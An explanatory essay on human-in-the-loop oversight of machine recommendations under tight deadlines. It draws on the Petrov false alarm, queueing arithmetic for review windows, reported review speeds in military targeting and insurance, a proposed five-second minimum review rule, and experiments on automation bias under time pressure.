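# Human-in-the-loop design for high-stakes AI decisions made by one officer under a deadline

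## One officer, a machine's recommendation and a few minutes

In a human-in-the-loop system, a machine's recommendation takes effect only if a person accepts it. Armed forces, hospitals and public agencies use such systems for decisions they do not want to leave to software, such as whether a radar track is a hostile missile, which building to strike, which patient to treat first, or whether to send a social worker to a child's home tonight. In the hardest cases, one officer, who may be a soldier or a civilian, has minutes or seconds to accept or reject the recommendation and cannot check how the machine arrived at it. Human-in-the-loop design means arranging the machine, the procedure and the organisation so that the officer's decision does some good. The best-known case of an officer facing such a decision, from 1983, involved a Soviet early-warning computer.

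### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet satellites that watched for missile launches. Ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave the Soviet leadership at most about 15 minutes to decide on a response. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that satellites watching the American missile fields for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust might extend that to 30. The Soviet Union had brought Oko into its command system only that year. Petrov did not normally work the operations desk. The Danish journalist Anna Libak, who interviewed him, reports in *Nuclear War* (2004) that he was deputy head of an analysis department, was filling in for a friend, and had written the instructions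 for the technical staff. According to TIME, he had also helped design and install the facility.

A siren went off and a panel lit up with the word "launch". Within minutes, the system reported four more launches and the display changed to "missile strike". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", which required the signal to pass 28 or 29 successive checks.

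He had some general knowledge and very little data to set against this. His training had taught him to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, according to Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, which draws on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*. An attack with only five made no sense to him. The system was new, and a case study by Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that a dozen Oko satellites had already failed. The perfect reliability score bothered him too, because he doubted that any signal could clear every check under that night's conditions. Neither radar nor telescope showed a missile.

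The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Petrov told the Associated Press that he trusted the radars more than the satellites (*Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015). But the radars picked up missiles only well after launch. The warning times given by Forden and colleagues imply that the radar screens would have stayed empty for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack, longer than the 8 to 10 minutes Petrov told Libak he had.

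Petrov could not know why the alarm had gone off. He put the odds that it was real at 50-50 and reported a false alarm. According to a reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, and in line with both the sun and a missile field in Montana. High clouds there probably reflected enough sunlight into its infrared sensors to look like rocket exhaust. By Petrov's account, Soviet scientists spent several years and wrote several thick reports on the cause.

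Accounts differ on whether he broke the rules in doing so. The BBC article says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, in breach of his instructions, but a few paragraphs later says he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. The telephone call fits the other accounts better. His centre existed to validate satellite warnings before forwarding them. Chatham House, again following Hoffman, describes a chain from Petrov to the warning system's headquarters, then to the general staff, and then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Forden and colleagues think the alarm may have travelled up that chain without him, and Petrov told Libak that his immediate superior already had the alarm on screen and told him to take it easy and do his job. If so, Petrov's contribution was a judgement about a warning that others could already see. He told the BBC that protocol required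 him to base that judgement on the computer readouts, and he went against them.

Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the 2000 reconstruction, does not think Petrov prevented a war. He told Korducki that Petrov could neither order nor stop a launch, that several command centres sat above his, and that the leadership would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars. Russia's mission to the United Nations likewise denied in 2006 that one person could start or prevent a nuclear war. *Skepticism*, a page on a website that honours Petrov, answers the mission by citing Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, who held that the Soviet system in 1983 expected an attack and was ready to retaliate very quickly. Podvig and Dvorkin describe the procedure, while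 Blair describes the state of mind of the people who would have had to follow it. Podvig's account seems firmer than Blair's, and nobody can show that Petrov was "the man who saved the world". Still, a confirmed warning could have led to a preliminary command, the step that made Soviet forces ready to receive a launch order, and Petrov's report made that less likely.

Petrov's superiors first praised him and promised a reward, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster. He never received it, and an investigating commission instead reprimanded him for failing to keep his log according to regulations. Petrov believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat, because a medal for him would have drawn attention to the failure of an expensive system and to the people who built it. He told Libak that he left the service a year later to care for his wife, who had a brain tumour. RFE/RL reports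 that he was reassigned, retired early and later had a breakdown, and the two accounts may both be true. Nearly all of this comes from interviews Petrov gave long afterwards, because the Soviet Union kept the incident secret and it became public only in the 1990s.

### What makes the problem hard

Four features of that night define the problem. First, the stakes were high and partly irreversible, and either mistake was dangerous. Confirming a false alarm could move the Soviet forces towards retaliation, while dismissing a real attack would waste the warning time the satellites were built to provide. Second, the missiles' flight time set a deadline that could not be extended. Third, one person had to give the answer. Fourth, that person could not inspect the basis for the machine's warning. Petrov had a count of launches and a reliability score, but he could not find out in ten minutes why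 a program had classed sunlight as rocket exhaust.

The officer's position would improve a great deal if any one of the four conditions were removed. If the action were reversible, the officer could act and correct it later. If the officer had a day to decide, engineers could go through the satellite data. A second decider could question the warning while the first dealt with headquarters, and a machine that showed its reasoning would at least give the officer something to check.

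Petrov was not strictly the sole decider, because he had at least three layers of command above him and decided only one step. But layers of command protect against error only if the people in them check the evidence themselves, and Petrov told the BBC that if he had passed the alarm on as real, "nobody would have said a word against it". He may have been wrong, but if he was right, he was closer to being the sole decider than the chain of command suggests.

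An officer in this position can trust the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, either by following its wrong advice or by missing what it failed to flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is right, or that is more reliable than one's own judgement. Petrov's correct decision on 26 September 1983 does not show that he resisted automation bias, because an officer who dismissed every alarm out of dislike for computers would also have been right that day. How much trust a machine deserves depends on its record over many alarms, and Oko's record was short and poor.

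Petrov did not verify the warning either. Verifying a recommendation means establishing that it is correct, whereas a recommendation is plausible if it fits what the officer already expects. Petrov found the warning implausible, which gave him good reason to doubt it but did not prove it false. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles, but a malfunction that displayed five hundred would have seemed plausible by that reasoning. Chatham House adds that he looked at readings from other Oko satellites and that they matched the warning. This is hard to reconcile with the reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, in which one satellite was on watch and the Soviet Union only later added another to view the same missile fields from a different angle. Even if he did check, agreement among sensors that shared a design and fed the same software would have been weak evidence. He needed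 independent evidence, meaning information that does not come from the data or the model behind the recommendation. The radars could have supplied it, but too late. By his own account, he knew he had been right once 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

### What the human is there to do

Petrov's superiors, the system's designers and the commission that examined his log seem to have wanted different things from him. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that present-day law has the same confusion. They count more than forty government policies in the United States that require human oversight of algorithms or human involvement in their decisions, and they complain that the people who write such rules rarely state what the human is for. They deliberately define a human in the loop loosely, as anyone involved in a particular decision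 made together with an algorithm, whether the machine waits for approval or goes ahead unless someone objects, and whether or not the person can affect the result. They also call the definition misleading, because it draws attention to the last person in the chain and away from those who chose the training data, set the thresholds and bought the system.

They list nine jobs that a human may be there to do, and four of them matter most under a deadline.

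The most obvious reason to involve a person is to correct the machine's errors. These include mistakes of fact, bias, and recommendations that are sound in general but wrong for the case at hand. For example, an algorithm that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that a blood transfusion is available, and a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can see that the assumption fails. But human reviewers can still miss many errors. Michigan once ran a system that accused people of unemployment fraud without any human review, and an audit found that 93 percent of its accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44 percent were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a clean measure of what reviewers add, but nearly half of the accusations that a person reviewed were still false. Those reviewers also did not face the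 time pressure of a missile attack.

A human may also be there to justify the decision by giving the people it affects reasons they can accept or contest. Others want a human there to protect dignity, because they think that letting a machine decide something important about a person treats that person as an object. A human may also be there to be accountable for the result. Crootof and colleagues accept that this role can be legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without those, the person takes blame that belongs elsewhere, which the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls being a "moral crumple zone".

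The five remaining jobs are to take over when the machine breaks down, slow the process, serve as a token that somebody has done something about the risk, keep a human employed, and help users deal with the system.

These jobs call for different powers, so a design that suits one can fail another. Crootof and colleagues note that a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who justifies decisions needs only to understand the machine's reasoning, and one who is there to take the blame needs only to be present. Under a deadline the jobs also compete for the same minutes. A screen full of explanation helps an officer who will have to give reasons, but reading it takes time the officer could have spent looking for independent evidence. Slowing the machine down is useful in stock trading but may be fatal in missile defence. A complete log serves accountability, but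 an officer who stops to write one during an alarm has less attention for deciding whether the alarm is real. The commission faulted Petrov over his log, although he had judged the alarm correctly.

How much each job matters depends on the setting. The military settings are missile warning, air defence and targeting, where software now recommends specific targets to commanders. By 2016 more than thirty states had air, rocket or missile defences that could run autonomously under human supervision. When the target is an incoming missile, a human is needed mostly for correction and accountability, because the target is not a person with a claim to dignity or reasons. On a child-protection hotline, a screener uses a risk score to help decide whether a report calls for an investigation, and the family has a strong claim to both dignity and reasons.

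Emergency medicine shows how far a civilian case can differ from Petrov's. Suppose hospital software flags a patient as likely to be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. The doctor on duty cannot see why it did so, has a full waiting room, and must decide soon whether to start treatment. All four features are present, in milder form. But the patient is in the next room, so the doctor can examine her, order a blood test or ask a colleague. The doctor can also usually stop a treatment that turns out to be unnecessary, and the patient can ask why it is recommended and refuse it.

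## How much time the officer really has

An officer with a ten-minute deadline has much less than ten minutes to think. Suppose a radar picks up an object ten minutes before the last moment at which an order to fire would still be useful. The computer takes two minutes to classify the object. The recommendation takes another minute to reach the officer's screen with its supporting data, and passing the order to the crew that fires takes two more. The officer gets what is left:

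10 − 2 − 1 − 2 = 5 minutes

These five minutes are the review window, the time left for judgement before the deadline after subtracting the time needed for sensing, processing, communication and carrying out the action.

A designer who subtracts average times will overestimate how much time the officer has. If the order takes four minutes to get through on a bad night, the window that night is three minutes. Response times also vary. Claims Journal (2017) describes a study in which drivers under no particular pressure took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take back control of an automated car, and concludes that designers should allow for the whole range instead of the average. The window also has to last until the officer has something to check. Petrov estimated that he had 8 to 10 minutes, but the radars would have needed about 15 to give him anything to check.

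If a faster computer cut classification from two minutes to ten seconds, the officer's window in the example could grow from five minutes to almost seven. Whether the officer gets that extra time depends on what sets the deadline. In missile defence, it is the missile's flight time, so every second saved is available for judgement. When the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, commanders largely set the deadline themselves, and they can use the saved time to strike sooner or to strike more targets.

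### Thirty recommendations an hour

Many systems send the officer a stream of recommendations. The officer's load, the share of each hour that reviewing takes up, is λ × s, where λ is the average number of recommendations that arrive in an hour and s is the average review time in hours. At thirty recommendations an hour and three minutes each, reviewing would take 90 minutes of every hour, an impossible load of 1.5. To bring the load down to 0.8, the officer has to cut the average review to 1.6 minutes. The official review window is still five minutes, but the officer can use only about a third of it.

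A load of 0.8 leaves the officer twelve free minutes in an average hour, but a backlog can still form because recommendations do not arrive exactly every two minutes. Sometimes none comes for ten minutes, and the officer cannot use that time to get ahead. Then four come at once, and the last one waits while the officer deals with the other three. The officer needs spare time to clear a backlog, so the closer the load gets to 1, the longer each backlog lasts and the more likely it is that another burst arrives before it clears.

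Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a formula for the simplest version of this problem. It assumes that one person reviews items in order, that the items arrive at random, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, which means they vary widely. If s is the average review time and ρ is the load, the average wait before a review starts is s × ρ / (1 − ρ). With an average review time of 1.6 minutes and a load of 0.8, that is 1.6 × 4, or 6.4 minutes. If the window is five minutes, a recommendation with the average wait would expire before the officer looked at it. The table applies the formula to thirty recommendations an hour. Its last column assumes that the officer reviews every one, however late.

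| Average review | Load | Average wait before the review starts | Share finished within five minutes of arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.25 | 10 seconds | over 99% |
| 1 minute | 0.50 | 1 minute | 92% |
| 1.2 minutes | 0.60 | 1.8 minutes | 81% |
| 1.6 minutes | 0.80 | 6.4 minutes | 46% |
| 1.8 minutes | 0.90 | 16.2 minutes | 24% |

To finish 95 percent of the reviews in time, the officer could spend only about 55 seconds on each, which is a load of roughly 0.45. The model is crude. If every review took exactly the same time, the wait at a load of 0.8 would halve to 3.2 minutes, but waiting and reviewing together would still take 4.8 of the five minutes. Bursts would make the wait longer, and they are likely because an enemy who fires one missile usually fires several. A real officer would also hurry as the queue grew, which would keep the queue short but make each review shallower.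 The log may therefore show no missed deadlines only because the officer stopped checking.

### Reported speeds in Iran, Gaza and an insurance company

The same arithmetic helps to interpret the figures that newspapers and officials often quote for how fast armed forces now pick targets. The most striking figures come from the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders used Palantir's Maven Smart System. This software combines radar, satellite and drone data with intercepted communications, identifies targets, and suggests which unit should attack them and with what. The New Yorker counted four clicks from identifying a target to destroying it, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

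According to press reports, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds. Over the first 38 days the White House counted more than 13,000 targets, or about one every four minutes. These averages don't show how long each review took, because reviewers worked in parallel and planners had prepared many of the targets earlier. If twenty reviewers had shared 1,000 targets around the clock and been busy 80% of the time, each target could have had 23 minutes of one person's attention. A single reviewer with the same schedule could have given each one 69 seconds. The strike count is consistent with either figure because it doesn't include how many people reviewed the targets or when.

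The number of people matters even more because Maven reduces it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. If the output is the same, each person now answers for about a hundred times as many targets. That may be harmless if the software has taken over the searching and sorting and left people free to check, but it is dangerous if a proper check takes as long as it did in 2003.

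Official statements do not show which of these happened. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures probably describe different steps, and neither is the time an officer spends on a target. Klare writes that officers are supposed to review every target before a strike, but he quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, who worries that their approval could become a formality.

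One reported review time comes from Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham wrote in +972 magazine about Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. One of his anonymous sources, an intelligence officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and handled dozens a day. The Israeli army denied that it worked this way and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues cite Elizabeth Dwoskin's later reporting for the Washington Post and conclude that the early accounts of checks lasting only seconds were likely incorrect. In their view, the important factor was how much confidence in an identification Israeli commanders had agreed to accept.

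Neither side has published a log of review times, so the 20 seconds should be treated as one officer's disputed testimony. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each would take only 20 minutes a day, so if his account is right, the number of recommendations did not force him to be so quick. Either other duties filled the day, or he and his superiors thought 20 seconds was enough. The second possibility would fit the explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer.

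Officers may spend very little time on each decision even without a deadline. In 2023 ProPublica reported, citing internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm picked out claims where the treatment did not match the diagnosis on an approved list, and a doctor signed the refusals. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors did not try to read the files and could sign fifty refusals in ten seconds. Cigna disputed the account. At the reported average, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours if each had taken one minute.

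At Cigna, the time pressure came from the volume of cases and the company's decision about how many hours of doctors' time to pay for, not from an emergency like an incoming missile. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that productivity targets and scarce time lead officials in public agencies to accept a machine's output routinely. Spatola, a social psychologist, is partly concerned with how people adapt to such conditions. But at a high enough load, even a perfectly sceptical reviewer has no choice but to accept the output, so an agency that wants its staff to check it has to budget enough hours for them to do so.

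### The five-second proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, wants Congress to set a minimum review time for weapons. Its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and vehicles. A commander could waive it if the mission required, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, gives examples: devices on armoured vehicles that destroy an incoming rocket within milliseconds, and guns that shoot down artillery shells and mortar rounds.

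ARI's figure of five seconds lies between two limits, each taken from a different kind of research. The lower limit comes from studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. ARI reads these studies as showing that people need at least three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation, that they keep improving it until about seven seconds, and that more time then helps less and less. The upper limit comes from an experiment on telling friend from foe in combat, in which a ten-second delay did harm.

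The main driving study is weaker support than this suggests. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people at an engineering university animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars they remembered on a map and marked how fast each was going relative to their own. Their accuracy on the number of cars stopped improving after about 7 seconds and on positions after about 12, but their judgement of speed was still improving at 20. Participants did not have to decide or do anything, and the study mostly measured whether they had noticed what was there. Lu, Coster and de Winter warn that it may underestimate the time people need, and they decline to recommend a general figure because the time depended so strongly on how complicated the traffic was.

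Other driving research points to more than five seconds. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* tested warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds in a simulator, and Lu and colleagues report that drivers needed at least 8 seconds to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as they did when driving themselves. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) put the time for visually distracted drivers at about 7 seconds. ARI can answer that it asks for a floor, which should be lower than what people need to do well. That is fair, but it makes five seconds a political compromise, not a number the research singles out.

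In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had 24 people play infantry soldiers with a hand-held display of where friendly troops were. When the display lagged ten seconds behind the real positions, the players shot more of their own side, even if they knew about the lag, but hit about as many enemies as before. The harm came from old data. Nobody made the players wait before firing, so the experiment does not set an upper limit on the officer's time. It does support a rule that the officer's screen must keep updating during the five seconds, since a frozen picture would be five seconds out of date when the officer decides.

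Even good driving studies would transfer poorly to the officer's task. A driver who looks up sees the road, while the officer sees only what the system displays about a target that may be hundreds of kilometres away. Most drivers can also brake if in doubt, and they have practised the task for years. The officer's hardest question is whether the machine has labelled the target correctly. Driving studies don't test this, because their participants have no reason to doubt that the cars on the screen are cars.

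In Viteznik's example, a naval intelligence officer sees a recommendation to attack a fast boat, with a confidence score of 94 percent. Five seconds would give her time to read the recommendation and stop it if she noticed it was absurd. She would not have time to find out whether the radio signal that the system picked up comes from the boat in the satellite image, or whether the system's training data included boats of that type. If the designers had put one piece of independent evidence next to the recommendation, such as a civilian ship's identification signal, she might take that in too. This would give her awareness and a chance of catching a gross error, but it falls well short of verification. ARI acknowledges this limit when it calls time "necessary but insufficient" and asks for training and better displays as well. It also cites the American Patriot crew that shot down a British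 Tornado in 2003 with less than ten seconds to act, a case that gives little reason to think five seconds would have been enough.

The load calculation shows another gap in the proposal. As Viteznik describes it, five seconds must pass between a recommendation and the attack it authorises. If ten recommendations appear together, all ten delays run at once, and the officer has half a second for each. To protect the officer's judgement, a law would have to limit how many decisions one person can face at a time, or start each delay only when the officer turns to that recommendation.

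Still, the rule would be useful whatever the exact number, because it would make human approval the legal default and require anyone who wanted to remove it to apply for an exception. In a June letter to Congress, ARI (2026) asked more broadly for enough time and information for genuine judgement. That better describes what an officer needs, but it is much harder to enforce than a fixed amount of time.

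Witnesses raised similar worries before Congress on 16 September 2026, doubting whether human approval was enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* for Military Times. This appears to be the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. The commission also put the +972 article on Lavender into its record. Three months earlier, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked that the speed and scale of military AI stay within what human minds can handle. Unlike a five-second minimum, this would limit volume as well as speed.

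### The price of waiting

One objection to a five-second rule is that an enemy may not wait. Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Iran campaign, said AI let his officers decide "faster than the enemy can react", and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators the United States had to stay ahead. Viteznik accepts that the rule would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian weapons that fire at machine speed. She replies that American systems already have delays in their data links, and that air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot already leave their supervisors a few seconds.

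How much a five-second delay matters depends on the target. It makes no difference for a building that has been on a target list for days. A fast boat at 40 knots covers about 100 metres in that time, which will seldom matter. A missile at the speed of sound covers 1.7 kilometres, which may well matter, but the proposal exempts defences against incoming missiles. The objection is strong mainly when two forces with autonomous weapons hunt each other's launchers or drones and the side that fires first survives. Nobody has published evidence on how often five seconds would decide such a fight.

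A deeper objection is that the last few seconds are the wrong time for judgement. In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), the retired general Eric Wesley and Aaron Poynton, a defence technology executive, imagine a commander who authorises an autonomous weapon to attack enemy armour for one hour within a fixed area. The commander sets the rules of engagement, the confidence thresholds and the conditions for calling off the attack. Wesley and Poynton ask what a second person adds by clicking "approve" at the end, perhaps after 18 hours awake and with no time for an independent review. They also note that a soldier who recognised 80 percent of vehicles on flash cards could be considered a battle-ready tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reached 98.8 percent.

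The flash cards are weak evidence, because recognising a tank is only part of deciding whether to attack it, and algorithms that do well in tests can fail in a new place. ARI notes that Maven's image recognition, trained on the Middle East, was not much use in Ukraine until its developers added pictures from there. The argument about timing is much better. Wesley and Poynton and ARI agree that a tired person with seconds to spare cannot review anything, and making the judgement earlier gives the commander hours. But the commander then has to judge a type of target and guess what will be in the area later. If a column of refugees enters it forty minutes later, the commander's planning will not have covered them. Earlier judgement therefore works best where little can change between the order and the attack, such as at sea or in an empty desert, and worst in a city. Wesley and Poynton accept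 this, and want the strictest human review for weapons that operate in populated areas or select people as targets.

A bill introduced in the House in July 2026 would write human oversight of AI weapons into federal law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). So far, only Pentagon policy requires it. Small Wars Journal reports that for five years the bill would also require the military to verify targets against a second source that did not come exclusively from AI. This requirement specifies a task rather than a number of seconds, so the review window would have to be long enough to consult that source. But a human source can still repeat the machine's mistake. The outdated intelligence maps that Klare mentions in connection with the strike on a school in Minab would have agreed with any target list that drew on them.

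## How people use machine advice under time pressure

Time pressure could make an officer rely on a machine's advice more or less. A hurried officer can save time by copying the machine's answer instead of working one out, but also by ignoring the advice and keeping a first impression. Much of the case for a minimum review time rests on the belief that hurried people rely on the machine more.

Psychologists usually test the effect of time pressure by giving people the same task with more and with less time. Some measure how far people move towards the advice, some count how often people accept wrong advice, and some measure only how well the person and machine perform together. A deadline can change one of these measures without changing the others, so the studies contradict each other less than they appear to from their headlines.

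### Twenty-eight pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Before some genetic tests for cancer, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. If there are too few, the test can give a false negative. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images. Nearly all were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They first worked alone. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with an estimate from a real image-recognition program on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The program was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

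Researchers often express how far advice moves someone as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20 percent, the program estimates 60 percent, and she settles on 40. The weight of advice is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.5, because she moved half the way to the program's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. If she went down to 10 percent instead, the weight would be −0.25. The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because it divides by zero.

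Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. For the pathologist who settled on 40, it also gives 0.5. For the one who went from 20 down to 10, it gives 10 / (10 + 50) = 0.17, which looks like mild reliance even though she moved away from the machine's advice.

On this measure, average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The difference is statistically significant but small. In the example, it would move the final estimate by 2.4 percentage points.

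To count outright mistakes, the researchers used a cut-off of 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the program's help, or about 7 percent, an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of the cut-off followed wrong advice to the other side. This was equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates each. In those cases, the final estimate was off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Chance could easily explain that gap, because there were only 19 cases in each group and the errors varied widely.

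Correct advice from the program also brought experts back to the right side of the cut-off in 29 estimates, fewer than the 38 it moved to the wrong side. Yet the program's help reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. An aid can thus improve the average estimate and still do slightly more harm than good at the cut-off, where the estimate determines the decision.

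The experiment's main weakness is that nobody repeated the task without advice. People seldom give the same estimate twice, so part of the change between the two rounds may have had nothing to do with the program. This especially affects the countdown result. A rushed first estimate tends to be further from the truth, so a second estimate two weeks later would tend to be closer to the truth, and to any program that was roughly right. The measure would count that change as reliance. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts also moved towards the program's estimate, though less, when it was worse than their own, so the advice probably had some influence. It is unclear how much of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 the advice explains. The researchers also point out that pathologists normally feel time pressure from the number of cases waiting rather than from a clock on each one.

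### When leaning on the machine makes sense

Even if the whole rise in reliance was real, it may have been justified rather than a sign of automation bias, because a deadline makes a person's judgment worse without making the machine less accurate.

If the person's and the machine's errors are independent and neither errs consistently in one direction, the best weight to put on the machine's advice is P² / (P² + M²), where P is the person's typical error and M is the machine's. If the program was exactly as accurate as an unhurried pathologist, with a typical error of 13.6 points, the best weight without a countdown is 0.5. Under the countdown, the pathologists' own error rose to 15.3 points, which raises the best weight to 0.56. The weights they actually gave the program were 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The match is partly luck, since the program's accuracy is assumed, but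 the increase is about what we would expect if the pathologists sensibly trusted themselves a little less when rushed.

In other tasks, a time limit harms human judgement far more. *The PERFORM Study* gave obstetrics and gynaecology scenarios to junior doctors and to AI language models. The doctors' accuracy fell from 73.2 percent without a time limit to 49.6 percent with one, while the models' fell from 76.9 to 67.5 percent. The doctors received no advice, so the study does not show how they would have used it. But the models' lead grew from about 4 points to about 18, so a doctor who gave the models' answers the same weight in both conditions would have given them the wrong weight in at least one.

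Some older military-style experiments found that people rely more on machine advice under time pressure and do better as a result. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of a diagnostic aid. Those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure they complied, and did as well as the aid or better, because they had less time to overrule it.

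This finding is reassuring only for someone who knows that the machine is reliable. In the laboratory, the experimenter holds the aid's accuracy constant. Petrov did not know whether Oko was reliable, and if he had complied because he was in a hurry, he would have been wrong.

Cummings's work on missile planning distinguishes between asking a machine for help and accepting what it offers. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, 2009), participants acted as strike planners matching missiles to missions. Towards the end, the researchers changed the timing requirements to put them under pressure. The planners then used the automation significantly more often, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. A planner can ask the computer for a solution and then rework it, so more requests do not necessarily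 mean more deference. In related work on the US Navy's Tomahawk missile, Cummings and Guerlain analysed the steps in the operator's decisions to find out what to automate, and considered it just as important to have found where automation should not be used.

### Advice before or after a first look

Airport luggage screening resembles the officer's task in some ways. The screener has seconds per bag, dangerous items are rare, and software increasingly suggests an answer. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices search X-ray images for guns and knives, with 5 or 10 seconds per bag. Participants viewed each image through a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each bag they had searched. For half the bags, a red or green signal showed in advance whether an automatic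 aid had found a weapon. The aid was right 85 percent of the time.

Participants with 5 seconds performed worse and searched less of the bags that contained no weapon, but they did not rely on the aid more than those with 10 seconds. The aid lowered performance overall, which the researchers attributed to its only moderate reliability. Novices using a mouse-driven window differ greatly from trained screeners, but the result is evidence against the idea that time pressure always makes people rely more on machine advice.

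Two laboratory experiments from 2022 kept the luggage task and changed when the advice appeared. Each participant had 4.5 seconds for some bags and 9 seconds for others, and worked either alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the advice came before the participant looked at the bag, and time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid. In the second, participants inspected the bag, saw the advice, and then made their final decision. Time pressure harmed only the people who worked alone, so advice that came after the person's own inspection seems to have removed the harm. In both experiments, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, though this result depends on what a person can add to the aid's judgement.

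The finding on order matters for design, but it compares two separate experiments, and the lack of measurable harm in the second does not prove that there was none. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, compared both orders within one experiment. Their 316 online participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens by working through logical rules on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the other 20 percent. Some participants also had a 60-second timer for each patient that turned red when it ran out, but they could continue after that.

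Swaroop and colleagues counted over-reliance as giving the AI's answer when that answer was wrong or second best. The timer raised over-reliance from 41 to 59 percent when people saw the advice first, and from 36 to 44 percent when they had to answer on their own first. The researchers describe the second increase as marginal. Yet accuracy under the timer was about the same with either order, at 74 and 76 percent, slightly above the AI's own 70 percent. People who saw the advice first were faster, taking 41 seconds per patient compared with 55.

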